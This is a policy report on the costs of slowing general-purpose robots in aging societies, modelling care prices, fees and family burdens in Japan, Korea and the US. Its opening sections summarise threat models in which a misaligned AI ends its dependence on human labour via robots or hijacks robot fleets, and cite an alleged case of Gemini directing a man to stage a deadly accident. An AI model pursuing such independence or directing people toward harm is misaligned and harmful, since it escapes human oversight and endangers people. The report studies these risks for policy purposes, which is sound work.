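# Who Would Bear the Costs of Slowing Robots in Aging Societies, and How Much Political Weight They Have

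## What slowing robots would mean, and why anyone proposes it

A general-purpose robot is a machine that people can tell to do many different physical tasks in places built for people, such as unloading a truck, tidying a kitchen or helping someone out of bed. A welding arm or a robot vacuum cleaner does only one job. Governments with aging populations hope for a great deal from general-purpose robots because the number of people who need care is growing while the number of people of working age shrinks. Some writers on AI risk see a reason to slow these robots down, because AI systems still need people for physical work and robots could do that work instead.

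Restraint here means any policy that deliberately slows the making or use of general-purpose robots. It would leave some people worse off. Frail older people might go without help that a robot would have given, relatives might have to provide more care themselves, and taxpayers might pay more for care, though some workers might keep jobs or wages they would otherwise have lost. How large the losses are, and whether the people who bear them could make a government change course, depends first on the purpose of restraint and what it would slow.

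### The argument from dependence

AI systems run on chips and electricity, and people mine the quartz, run the chip factories and power stations, and replace the cables. If everyone died, the AI systems would eventually stop. A system whose goals conflicted with human ones would therefore cut off its own supplies by killing or disabling everyone. Robots that could do the mining, building and repair would end this dependence on people. Slowing the arrival of such robots would prolong that dependence and give people more years to make AI systems safer, or to notice that one of them is unsafe.

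The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* cites a lawsuit that illustrates this dependence on a small scale. The suit alleges that Google's Gemini directed a man to a storage unit at Miami airport to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. The truck never came and he went home. The alleged plan needed a person to carry it out. The institute wants more research into making robots safe and does not ask for fewer of them.

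*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how AI's dependence on human labour could end. It is a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They begin with AI-directed human labour, in which software plans the work, watches through phones or other sensors, and tells people what to do next. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers more productive, improving how firms are run and moving people from office jobs into manual ones. AI would still need a great many workers until fully autonomous robot factories could do all the physical work, including building more machines. Further off, they imagine nanotechnology, very small machines that might copy themselves in days or weeks.

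The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-replicating robots would initially double in about one year. One of their two methods starts with an American manual worker, who earns about $40,000 a year. A humanoid that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories costs more than renting space, and building them quickly costs more still, which lengthens the estimate to one or two years. Replacing human engineers with cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. At that rate, ten thousand robots would become ten million in about ten years, or sooner if production became easier along the way, as they expect. A limit imposed late in this process would gain little time. However, the estimate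 assumes that AI can already control a robot's body as well as people control their own, which is the hard part.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about whether that is close. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lee is a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", which could maintain and expand itself without any human labour. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

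Cotra believes today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their software is poor, so better AI would quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies themselves fall short. Human hands sense and adjust in ways that no robot hand matches, and a prototype that runs for an hour or two and breaks after a few days is far from a body that works for thirty years. Even with a good prototype, he expects it would take ten to twenty years to build the hundred million or more needed. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but have not. He also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of the people who run chip factories. Cotra replies that firms will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable. The record of robotics supports Lee, but Cotra expects AI to change in a way that would make that record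 a poor guide, and no evidence yet settles the disagreement. They agree that the main things to watch are how many humanoids firms produce, how capable they are and what they cost.

Their conversation also exposes weaknesses in the case for restraint. AI's dependence on people is a matter of degree. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, and she worries about a time when it needs only thousands, because a small group of coerced or willing helpers might then be enough. Specialised machines could greatly reduce the number needed without any humanoid robots. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that AI could end its dependence through tiny semi-biological machines instead of robots. A limit on general-purpose robots would prevent neither. Damon Binder has also argued that if only one country limited robots, they would be built in other countries that allow them.

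So the argument supports the modest claim that slowing robots could prolong AI's need for people, if general-purpose robots are what would end that need and if enough of the countries able to build them took part in the slowdown.

### What a government could actually do

Nobody has to ban robots outright to slow them. A government could use any of these:

- a cap on the number of general-purpose robots that firms may make, import or sell each year;
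- a licence that a maker or user must obtain first;
- a tax on each robot, or on the work it does;
- a rule that a human operator control or supervise the robot, which keeps a wage in the cost of every task;
- a ban on particular combinations of abilities, everywhere or only in sensitive places;
- limits on design, such as speed, grip strength or the computing power a robot carries.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) propose bans on combinations of capabilities and limits on design in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from RAND, the American policy research organisation. They fear a somewhat different danger, that a hostile state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI could take over millions of robots already in homes and streets, perhaps through one malicious software update. They are most troubled by robots that combine free movement, deft handling of objects and enough computing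 power to run a general AI model.

Vermeer and colleagues conclude that there are few, if any, "no regrets" options, meaning broad restrictions on what robots can do that would reduce the risk without also hurting the economy. The abilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker. A hacked vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but a vacuum cleaner also cannot lift anyone out of a bath. Bans are hard to enforce too, since a maker can meet the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would have a very large number of robots to check. These conclusions are the judgment of policy analysts, who put no figures on either the risk or the economic loss. They still want governments to favour specialised designs, set security standards, ban the most dangerous combinations and start now, while designs are still cheap to change.

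Several of their proposals would not slow robots much. Requiring robots to have cable-only software updates, an encrypted channel through which a person can take control, and a safe way to shut down would make hijacking harder, but robots could still spread as fast as buyers wanted them. These measures would do little to prolong AI's dependence on people. Caps, taxes and operator rules would do more, but they would also burden would-be users most.

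No confirmed case has come to light of a government restraining robots to keep AI dependent on people, though one may exist. Vermeer and colleagues offer proposals, but neither they, nor Forethought, nor Cotra and Lee name a country that has done this. The closest case in recent news is in China, where regulators have slowed a rush of stock-market listings by humanoid makers, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026). That affects how firms raise money but doesn't limit the robots they may build.

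### Cost as the difference between two futures

There is no existing policy to observe, so the cost of slowing robots to a person or group has to be estimated by comparing a future with robots to one where they are fewer or arrive later. Using today as the baseline would miss some losses. A nursing home that has no robot now and still has none in 2035 may have lost the work a robot would have done by then. Safety benefits are counted separately so that they can be weighed against the cost afterwards.

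Two quantities drive the answer: how good the robots would have been, and how long the delay lasts. If *b*(*t*) is the benefit that robots would bring in year *t*, and restraint pushes the whole course of development back by *D* years, then

loss up to year *T* = sum of [*b*(*t*) − *b*(*t* − *D*)] over all years up to *T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly benefit starts at zero in 2030 and grows steadily until 2040. A five-year delay would then eliminate three-quarters of the total benefit by 2040, because the lost years are the later ones, when the robots are most useful. If robots never become very good at care, even a long delay would lose almost none of the benefit.

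The dispute between Cotra and Lee therefore affects both how much harm slowing robots would do and how much protection it would offer. If Lee is right and capable humanoids are decades away, restraint in the 2030s would do little harm and offer little protection. If Cotra is right, both the harm and the protection would be large. In an intermediate case, a robot might become good enough to wash and dress people long before any set of robots could run a mine or a chip factory. During those years, restraint would set back care and add little to safety, unless it also slowed the industry that would later build the more capable machines.

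### Care, and the robots available for it

Long-term care is help over months or years with daily activities such as washing, eating and moving about. Paid care workers provide it in people's homes or in nursing homes, and relatives or friends provide it as unpaid caregivers. A person who needs help but gets none has an unmet need. Japan, Germany and South Korea each have care insurance, a compulsory public scheme that pays most of the cost. It usually pays a regulated price, a fee that the government sets and that does not rise automatically when care is scarce.

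Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.72 million in 2040, according to official figures in a document from Japan's Association for Technical Aids (テクノエイド協会). The 2040 figure is the sum of prefectures' estimates of the staff needed to meet expected demand for services. Meeting that demand would take about 570,000 more workers than in 2022, though some of those posts may be filled.

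The technology that already helps in care homes is mostly simpler than a humanoid robot. In *省力化投資促進プラン* (2025), a draft plan for saving labour in care, Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) judged that record-keeping software and monitoring devices that help staff choose when to visit a resident's room at night both worked well. Restraint as defined here would not affect either, because neither is a general-purpose robot.

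General-purpose robots are still in trials. Their recent progress comes from robot foundation models, large AI models that turn a plain instruction and a camera image into movements. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, published tests typically report success on 80 to 90% of attempts under controlled conditions. Failing one time in ten is a nuisance when handling towels but unacceptable when lifting a frail person. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, September 2026) shows a wheeled humanoid carrying dishes on a tray during a trial at a hospital in Nagoya, a fair example of the jobs now within reach.

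Work that involves touching people is harder. AIREC, a Japanese humanoid robot designed for caregiving, can help a person sit up or put on socks, and can also fold laundry and cook scrambled eggs. Its developer, Sugano, said in BusinessWorld's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan’s aging population* that he did not expect it to be ready for care facilities until around 2030, at an initial price of at least 10 million yen, or about $67,000. He also said that other humanoids rarely come into direct contact with people.

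### Japan's plan for ten million robots

Japan's government is trying to speed up the development and use of robots. In July The Manila Times (2026) reported a target of 10 million AI-equipped robots by 2040, along with public funding of up to 1 trillion yen over five years for a Japanese AI model. The target comes from the AI Robotics Strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議, 2026), which a liaison council of ministries issued on 26 March 2026 and amended on 27 May. It calls for robots "on the scale of" 10 million in eighteen fields, including care. The strategy focuses on multi-purpose robots, whether they walk or roll, and leaves self-driving cars and drones to other policies. The ministries also want Japan to win more than 30% of a world market they expect to reach 60 trillion yen by 2040.

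Most of these robots will not go to care. The accompanying sector roadmaps, ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議's *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), set targets for 2040 of 2.21 million robots in small-batch manufacturing and 1.6 million in warehousing and delivery, together almost two-fifths of the total. For care, the short-term plans up to 2030 list three tasks: recording care data, cleaning and tidying rooms, and serving and clearing away meals. They do not include washing, dressing or lifting people. The ministries say progress has to be gradual because legged robots still have trouble walking steadily even in simple surroundings, and AI-controlled arms manage only simple work and do it slowly. Delicate work with the fingers is a goal for about 2030 onwards.

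The 10 million figure seems to be an ambition. The roadmaps' targets depend on the government finding all the policy resources it needs. According to the strategy itself, earlier robot plans from 2015 and 2019 led to trials and showcase projects, but robots spread less widely than the ministries had hoped. Japan already has rules that slow some robots. To prevent injuries, employers must put fences or other barriers around industrial robots that could endanger workers, except those of 80 watts or less. The ministries are now reviewing how such rules should apply to AI robots.

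A restraint policy written with mines and chip factories in mind could also apply to nursing homes, because general-purpose robots can work in all of these places. The rest of this report assumes that care robots face the same caps, licences, taxes or operator rules as other robots. Exempting them would shift much of the burden from older people and their families to other users of robots.

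## How the cost of restraint reaches people

A government that taxes robots bills whoever makes or buys them, but someone else may end up paying. If the maker adds the tax to its price, nursing homes pay it. If the homes then raise their fees, residents pay it. If the homes can't raise their fees, they have to save on something else, such as staff. Economists call who ends up bearing a cost its incidence. A cap on robots has an incidence too, although nobody gets a bill, because the work those robots would have done falls to other people or doesn't get done.

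A law can impose a cost on employers that they do not end up bearing. Ruffini (2020), in *Worker earnings service quality and firm profitability*, found that when the minimum wage rose by 10%, low-skilled staff in American nursing homes earned 1 to 2% more and fewer of them left, while the homes fully offset the extra labour cost.

### Care at a market price

In a free market, the less elastic side bears more of a cost. Elasticity is the percentage by which supply or demand changes when the price changes by one percent. People who need help getting out of bed cannot easily buy less of it, so their demand is inelastic. Care workers can leave for a shop or a warehouse if pay falls, and come back if it rises, so their supply is more elastic. For a small tax on each hour of care, with both elasticities written as positive numbers,

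buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

If the supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity 0.3, buyers bear 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of the tax and care workers bear the other 23%. The split is the same whichever of them sends the money to the tax office.

Restraint removes hours of care instead of taxing them, but the outcome depends on the same two elasticities. Imagine a town, with invented numbers throughout, whose residents need 1,000 hours of care a week. Without restraint, robots would give 150 of those hours and care workers 850. Restraint takes the robots away. At the old price people still want 1,000 hours and care workers offer only 850, so the price climbs until the two match:

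price rise = missing hours ÷ (demand elasticity × all hours + supply elasticity × care workers' hours)

= 150 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000 + 1 × 850) = about 13%.

The higher price brings in about 111 more paid hours and cuts demand by about 39, which together account for the missing 150. (The sum treats both responses as straight lines and assumes that care workers' pay moves with the price.)

Demand falls by those 39 hours even though people need as much help as before. A man who cuts his helper's visits from seven a week to six because of the price still needs seven, so either a relative covers the missing visit or he goes without.

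If care cost $20 an hour to begin with, it now costs about $22.60. Users lose roughly $2,560 a week, counting the higher price on the hours they still buy and a small amount for the hours they give up. Care workers gain about $2,360. So in a free market, restraint mostly moves money from people who need care to care workers. The town as a whole loses the remaining $200, plus whatever profit the robots' owners would have made, which could be large if robots were cheap to run.

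### Care at a fixed price

Now suppose the town has care insurance and the government fixes the fee at $20. Losing the robots does not change the fee, so it gives care workers no reason to offer more hours and users no reason to ask for fewer. Paid care therefore falls by the full 150 hours. If relatives replace 60% of those hours, they provide 90, and the other 60 become unmet need.

Care workers gain nothing this time, and users pay no more per hour. The insurance scheme saves money. If robots billed at the same rate as people, it would have paid for 1,000 hours a week without restraint. It now pays for 850, so its weekly bill drops from $20,000 to $17,000. A finance ministry looking only at its own accounts would see restraint as a small success, because budgets don't include the time relatives lose or the baths and meals that nobody helps with.

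A government under pressure may later raise the fee. If the fee rises by 13% and the whole increase goes to care workers' pay, this restores the 111 lost hours. If users pay a tenth of the fee and react to their higher share as they would to any price, demand falls by 39 hours. The town then gets the same hours of care as in the free market and spends about $21,700 a week, $1,700 more than it would have with robots, but contributors and taxpayers cover nine-tenths of the difference. If employers pass on only half of the fee increase, it restores about 55 hours instead of 111.

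| The town without robots | Paid hours | Hours from families | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free market, price up 13% | 961 | 23 | 16 |
| Fixed fee | 850 | 90 | 60 |
| Fee raised 13%, all of it reaches pay | 961 | 23 | 16 |
| Fee raised 13%, half of it reaches pay | 905 | 57 | 38 |

Each row assumes that families replace 60% of whatever paid care disappears.

### Japan's fees and staffing rules

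Japan sets the price of long-term care through a detailed national schedule, which the government revises every three years. The schedule gives each service a number of units, and each unit is worth ten yen, or more where wages are high (Kondo 2019, *Impact of Increased Long-Term Care Insurance Payments on Employment and Wages*). Half of the money for long-term care insurance comes from taxes and most of the rest from compulsory premiums. About nine in ten users pay 10% of the fee, and people with higher incomes pay 20 or 30%.

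Nursing homes cannot charge more when beds are scarce. They compete on location, convenience and quality, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues). Custodial homes, where residents usually stay for the rest of their lives, are about 97% full, and homes for rehabilitation after a hospital stay are about 90% full. Because fees are fixed and few beds are empty, a staff shortage means that residents wait longer for help, or that a home closes beds it cannot staff and the people who would have filled them stay with their families.

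Japan also requires nursing homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and a home could not use robots to go below that minimum. Most homes are well above it. Custodial homes average 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse and rehabilitation homes 1.5, although these figures overstate the margin because they count part-time staff the same as full-time staff. Under restraint, a home that lost enough staff to reach the minimum would have to take fewer residents.

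The town example assumes that an hour of robot work replaces an hour of human work, but Japan's early care robots did not work that way. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes in 2017, about a quarter of which had robots, mostly bed monitors and lifting aids. To separate the effect of robots from that of good management, they used differences in how many robots prefectures planned to subsidise. Robots led to about 28% more care workers, all of the increase being in part-time and temporary staff, and managers were less likely to report trouble keeping people. The survey did not record hours, so total hours may not have risen. If general-purpose robots also helped homes keep staff, removing them would reduce the town's 850 hours of human work too, and the town would lose more than 150 hours in total. But the 2017 robots each did one job and would not be restricted, so the study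 is only weak evidence about the effect of losing general-purpose robots.

Raising the fee does not reliably bring workers back. In 2012 Japan changed the regional premiums, which moved the price of a unit by between −2.8% and +4.2%, depending on the municipality. Kondo compared day care centres, home-visit services and group homes for people with dementia before and after the change. Where the fee rose, contributors and taxpayers paid more for care, but existing providers did not employ more people, and care workers' monthly pay and hours stayed about the same. Bonuses may have gone up a year later. Kondo could not check whether new providers had opened, and a change of a few percent may be too small to show much. Still, the same result in the town would put it below the bottom row of the table.

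Funding higher care fees also meets resistance. OhmyNews' *65세가 65세를 돌본다... 25년 먼저 시작한 나라의 경고* (2026), an opinion piece by a South Korean care worker, describes Japan as stuck in a loop in which better pay for care workers raises premiums and user charges, which provokes new opposition. Japan's care fees rose by 1.59% in 2024. South Korea is now going through the same sequence. OhmyNews' *내년 장기요양보험료율 0.9994%, 가구당 월 1100원 오른다* (2026) reports that the country's contribution rate will rise by 5.78% in 2027, partly to improve care workers' conditions.

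### Private payers and Medicaid in the United States

Restraint on robots could reach residents of American nursing homes through higher prices or thinner staffing. Some residents pay privately, at prices the home sets. Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money, pays for more than 60% of nursing home days, usually at a fixed daily rate that each state sets. If restraint made staff scarcer and more expensive, a home could charge its private residents more but would have to wait for the state to raise the Medicaid rate. A home with few private residents could raise little money this way. Staffing would become thinner for Medicaid residents and, to some extent, for private residents too, because the same staff look after everyone.

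*Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies* (Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways Illinois raised its Medicaid rate for nursing homes. In 2019 the state raised the rate without tying it to staffing, and staffing did not change in the short run. In 2022 it tied extra money to staffing. On top of a base rate of about $182 a day, homes that reached 70% of a clinical staffing target received $9 a day for each Medicaid resident, rising to $38.68 at 125%. The typical home added about 106 hours of staffing a week, mainly by hiring new nursing assistants.

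Each extra dollar of the 2022 money bought 86 cents' worth of staffing in homes with many Medicaid residents. It bought only 4 cents' worth in homes with few, because many of them already had enough staff to collect the payment without hiring anyone. So the number of hours a fee rise brings back to the town depends on its conditions as well as its size. Japan's 2012 premiums did not require providers to hire more people, which may be one reason they had so little effect.

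### How elastic care really is

The town's elasticities are invented but not far from what researchers have measured. On the demand side, *Co-payments in long-term home care* (Non, 2017) studied a 2013 Dutch reform that raised home care charges by about 42% on average for people with substantial savings. Each 1% rise in the charge reduced the use of care by 0.14% over the first year as a whole, and by 0.26% by the end of that year, close to the town's 0.3. Fewer people took up care, but those who did used as many hours as before. The effect was stronger among people who lived with someone else, which suggests that a partner or relative stepped in. These people paid a subsidised charge of at most a quarter of the true cost. Someone facing the full price might cut back more, or might cut back less because they already use only the care they cannot do without.

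Vadean, Allan and Teo (2024), in *Wages and labour supply in the Adult Social Care sector*, used English staff records from 2016 to 2022 to measure how pay affected care workers' chance of leaving, and from that estimated the elasticity of labour supply. For residential care they found an elasticity of 1.80, or about 1 before they corrected for differences between workers that the records miss. They recommend using 1.80 rather than their estimate of 3.85 for all care, which they distrust because some home-care employers quote an hourly wage that leaves out travel time.

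The elasticity varied widely with experience. It was close to zero for people with less than two years in the sector, perhaps because newcomers try the work and leave if it doesn't suit them, whatever it pays. It was also close to zero for people with ten years or more, but workers in between responded strongly to pay.

With 1.80 in place of 1, the price in the free-market town rises by 8% instead of 13%, and care workers supply 125 of the missing hours. These results may be too favorable to restraint, because Vadean and colleagues measured what happens when care pay rises and other employers' wages stay the same. Restraint would also slow robots in warehouses and factories, so those employers would compete for the same workers.

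Studies of single employers give even more hopeful results, but they are less useful here because one employer can hire workers away from others nearby, which a whole country cannot do. Matsudaira (2014), in *Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, found that American nursing homes that had to hire more aides under a new staffing law could do so without raising pay relative to their competitors. An elasticity of about 1 therefore seems a fair guess for a country that slows robots everywhere at once, though it may be too high where the working-age population is shrinking.

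### Could better pay or immigration fill the gap?

The main objection to counting all this as a cost of restraint is that a country could replace the missing robots with people, by paying care workers more or admitting more of them from abroad. Both would help, and each would change a different number in the example.

The pay rise needed to bring back all 150 hours in the fixed-fee town depends on the supply elasticity. Pay would have to rise by about 18% if the elasticity is 1, and by about 10% if it is 1.80. If the fee rose by the same percentage and users' charges somehow did not reduce demand, the town would spend about $3,500 a week more than it would have with robots in the first case and about $2,000 more in the second. Contributors and taxpayers, rather than frail people and their families, would bear most of that cost.

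Actual pay rises have been smaller than that. Japan's government planned support worth 10,000 yen a month for each care worker, or up to about 19,000 where employers meet certain conditions, according to Mynavi News' *介護職員の6割が賃上げに期待、希望額は「月5万円以上」が最多* (2026). Against average monthly pay of about 314,000 yen, that is a rise of 3 to 6%, which at an elasticity of 1 would bring the town between 27 and 51 hours. A recruitment firm asked 474 people working in care for the minimum rise they would want. A third would settle for roughly what the government offered, but another third wanted at least 50,000 yen, or about 16%. Most respondents were users of a job-search service, and survey answers about pay are a poor guide to whether people will quit.

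South Korea, at least, seems to have a reserve of care workers to draw on. According to the OhmyNews opinion piece, about three million people there held a care worker's certificate in 2024, but only 22.6% of certificate holders were working in care in October 2025. The piece attributes this to heavy lifting, irregular hours and low pay. These figures don't show how many would return for 10 or 18% more pay, since some may have left for good or grown too old for the work.

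If immigrants supplied another 50 hours of care at the existing wage, raising the total from 850 to 900, the shortfall would drop from 150 hours to 100. In a free market the price would rise by about 8%. Under a fixed fee, families would provide 60 of the missing hours and 40 would go unmet. Japan has opened several routes for foreign care workers, including a skilled-worker visa introduced in 2019, but keeping them is difficult. Eggleston and colleagues report that a substantial share of the migrant nurses who passed Japan's national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left the country, for reasons that included the language, the workplace culture and the demands of the job.

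The objection is also limited, because pay rises and visas reduce the cost of restraint only if the country would not otherwise have granted them. A country short of care workers may raise pay and admit migrants whether or not it slows robots. If it would have admitted the migrants who provide the 50 hours anyway, their hours belong in the 850 from the start and don't offset the loss of the robots.

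### A short delay and a permanent limit

Suppose the town goes without robots for two years and then gets them. If the town is in Japan, the delay might end before the next fee revision. Few people would retrain for care work because of a two-year shortage, and employers would hesitate to raise pay when they could not easily lower it again. So the town stays close to the fixed-fee row of the table, with families providing 90 hours of care and another 60 hours going unprovided. The burden falls on people who are frail during those two years and on their relatives. Some of the frail will die before the robots arrive and never benefit from them. Contributors pay nothing extra and might pay less.

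A permanent limit gives the fee time to rise and people time to train, move or change jobs. Sullivan's *Monopsony Power in the Market for Nurses*, an older study of American hospitals, shows roughly how much time matters. A hospital that wanted 10% more nurses had to raise pay by about 7.9% to get them within one year, but by only about 2.6% to get them within three. Hospitals can poach from each other, so these figures are too optimistic for a whole country, but there is no obvious reason to expect time to have the opposite effect there. If the supply elasticity in the free-market town were 0.5 at first and tripled to 1.5, the price rise would shrink from 21% to under 10%, and the hours that users give up would fall from 62 to 29.

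As the fee catches up, contributors and taxpayers bear more of the cost, and many of them are young now and will be paying for decades. Care workers keep whatever part of the higher fee reaches their pay. Frail people still lose, though less for each hour of robot work the limit prevents. But the number of those hours would keep growing as robots elsewhere improved and more people needed care, so a permanent limit could still harm each new generation of frail people more than the last.

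A limit that the government calls temporary but renews every year could be worse for frail people than either a short delay or a permanent limit. Each renewal would look like another short delay, too brief to justify training for the work or permanently raising the fee, so the changes that make a permanent limit easier to bear might never happen. South Korea already has a small version of this problem with pay. It has extended a temporary supplement for care workers in nursing homes to the end of 2027, and the care worker writing in OhmyNews doubts that a bonus with an end date will persuade many people to stay in the job.

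## Frail older people

When an hour of care is missing, a frail person can have to wait until next week for a bath, or wet the bed while waiting for help to the toilet. Someone who cannot turn over in bed can develop a pressure ulcer from lying too long in one position. In the town with a fixed fee, 60 hours of care a week went unfilled because no robot was available. How much frail people would lose depends on whether a robot could have done the work, which is far more certain for some kinds of help than for others.

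### Who already goes short

Many older people already lack help, even without limits on robots. Japan's nursing homes are nearly full, and care jobs have about twice as many openings per applicant as jobs in general, according to Eggleston and colleagues. Illinois nursing homes hired more staff once the state paid for it, which suggests that residents had been getting too little care. In South Korea, most people certified as care workers have other jobs or don't work. These are signs of a shortage, but they don't show how many people go without help.

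People who live alone would probably bear much more than their share of any further loss. In an invented example, 30 people each lose one visit a week. Ten have no relative who can step in, while the relatives of the other 20 cover nine visits out of ten. Families then replace 18 of the 30 visits, or 60%, the same share as in the town. Ten of the 12 visits that nobody makes would have gone to the people with no relative to call on. The response to the Dutch reform of home care charges is consistent with this pattern, since people who lived with someone else cut back more on paid help than people who lived alone.

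Money offers some protection, because a person with savings can hire help outside the insurance scheme, while a Medicaid resident has to accept whatever staffing the state's rate will buy. But wealthy people would also be the first to own robots. The developer of the AIREC robot expects it to sell for at least 10 million yen. In 2017 Japanese prefectures typically paid half the cost of a care robot, up to 100,000 yen, which is at most 1% of that price. So in the early years, slowing robots would mostly keep them from well-off households and nursing homes. Public money could help poorer households get robots sooner. South Korea's welfare ministry intends to move from pilot projects to supplying care robots, with support through vouchers and welfare equipment, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026).

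The effect on frail older people would also depend on where they live. In 2017, Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise between zero and 1.16 robots per nursing home. Eggleston and colleagues found that one more planned robot per home was associated with an increase of about 43 percentage points in the chance that a home had any robots. A national limit would narrow some of these regional differences by holding back the better-supplied prefectures. It would probably do the most harm where the working-age population is shrinking fastest, because homes there have the fewest people to hire instead.

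People with dementia may be the most exposed. They often need someone to watch over them as well as wash and feed them, and they may be unable to complain when nobody comes. They are also hard to include in research, so less is known about what robots could do for them.

### Robots and residents' health in Japan

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on residents. The three economists, who also worked on the 2017 subsidy study, surveyed managers of Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 about robots, staffing, other technology, management and the quality of care. The resulting panel data follow the same homes over time. The first round appears to be the January 2020 survey of more than 700 managers that Eggleston and colleagues mention.

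Lee and colleagues studied transfer robots, which help staff lift and turn people; mobility robots, which residents use to move about and bathe; and monitoring robots, such as bed sensors that alert staff when someone gets up. Homes that adopted more robots physically restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, especially where the robots were for monitoring. One plausible reason is that staff who are alerted as soon as a confused resident gets out of bed have less need to tie him down.

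*Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a short summary by the American technology think tank ITIF, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Pressure ulcers fell by 26% and residents had 7% fewer falls at night, while productivity and revenue rose by 2%. If ten residents in a hundred had ulcers, a 26% drop would leave seven or eight. The summary gives no figure for restraints and no separate results for different kinds of robot.

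Mobility robots were associated with more falls. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lee and colleagues suggest that vulnerable people can get into trouble when they use new technology to move around more. More falls do not necessarily mean worse care, because a resident strapped into a chair rarely falls. But a broken hip can end an old person's independence, and a general-purpose robot that encouraged frail people to walk would carry the same risk.

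Homes with more transfer and monitoring robots also had longer waiting lists, perhaps because families preferred those homes or because busier homes bought more robots. A waiting list depends on a home's popularity as well as on how many people lack care, so limiting robots could shorten the list at a particular home without helping anyone on it.

None of this proves that the robots prevented the ulcers. Following the same home over two years controls for whatever stays constant, such as building or location, but other things may have changed along with the robots. For example, a new manager might buy bed sensors and better mattresses in the same month. The pandemic also disrupted nursing homes between the two surveys. Lee and colleagues describe their results as associations, but ITIF writes as if the robots caused the improvements.

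In the 2017 data, homes with a human resources manager were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a robot, and homes trying to keep staff by improving wages were about 9 points more likely. Homes like these might have fewer ulcers even without robots. But homes with robots also had a slightly larger share of their residents in the two highest of Japan's five levels of need, 64% against 62%, which would make the robots look worse than they were. Sensors can also distort the records by catching falls that staff would have missed.

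Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies to better identify how robots affect staffing and revenue, but they did not apply that method to ulcers, restraints or falls. The link between robots and residents' health is therefore promising but unproven.

### Trials of companion, feeding and lifting robots

Researchers have run many randomised trials of companion robots, with modest results. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 trials with 2,476 participants, some of them children, and could combine results from 20. They compared people with and without a robot on seven outcomes, measuring the differences in standard deviations so that results from different questionnaires were on the same scale.

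Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, showed a statistically significant improvement, with a gap of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, this result lost statistical significance in five of six cases. For quality of life, the gap was 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71), so the robots could have helped or done some harm. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use. They included only robots that interact socially, so their results do not cover lifts or bed sensors.

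*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke or talk to it. The researchers assigned six Japanese group homes for people with dementia to one or three hour-long sessions a week for a month. Among the 85 residents analysed, more frequent sessions reduced the burden that staff reported by 3.3 points on a 60-point scale. Residents' symptoms improved by about 2 points out of 36, but that difference could have been due to chance.

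The trial had no group without a robot, and the pandemic ended it early. Staff who knew how often PARO came supplied the ratings, and the homes left out residents who seemed to dislike it. The trial was therefore likely to favour the robot, yet the clearest benefit went to the people looking after the residents.

Companion robots may do more for people living alone. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, gave a small talking robot to 34 lonely older people in and around Tokyo for four weeks and compared them with 34 who had none. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group on a scale from 20 to 80, less than the 7-point difference the researchers had treated as meaningful when planning the trial. Human operators wrote the robot's conversational replies, day and night, so participants were partly enjoying human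 attention. The trial also excluded anyone certified as needing long-term care, so it did not test the robot on frail people.

Other results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot became less lonely and depressed than those without. It also describes a study in which users of another robot, Hyodol, showed no statistically significant improvement. *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents* followed nursing home residents who used robots for video visits with their families. The residents seemed less lonely over time, but the sample was too small to distinguish the changes from chance.

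One trial suggests that taking a robot away can do harm. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a study of 103 nursing home residents in which symptoms that caregivers found distressing eased while residents had a companion robot called Kabochan and returned after researchers withdrew it. If general-purpose robots had the same effect, removing them from homes that already relied on them would be harder on residents than delaying their arrival.

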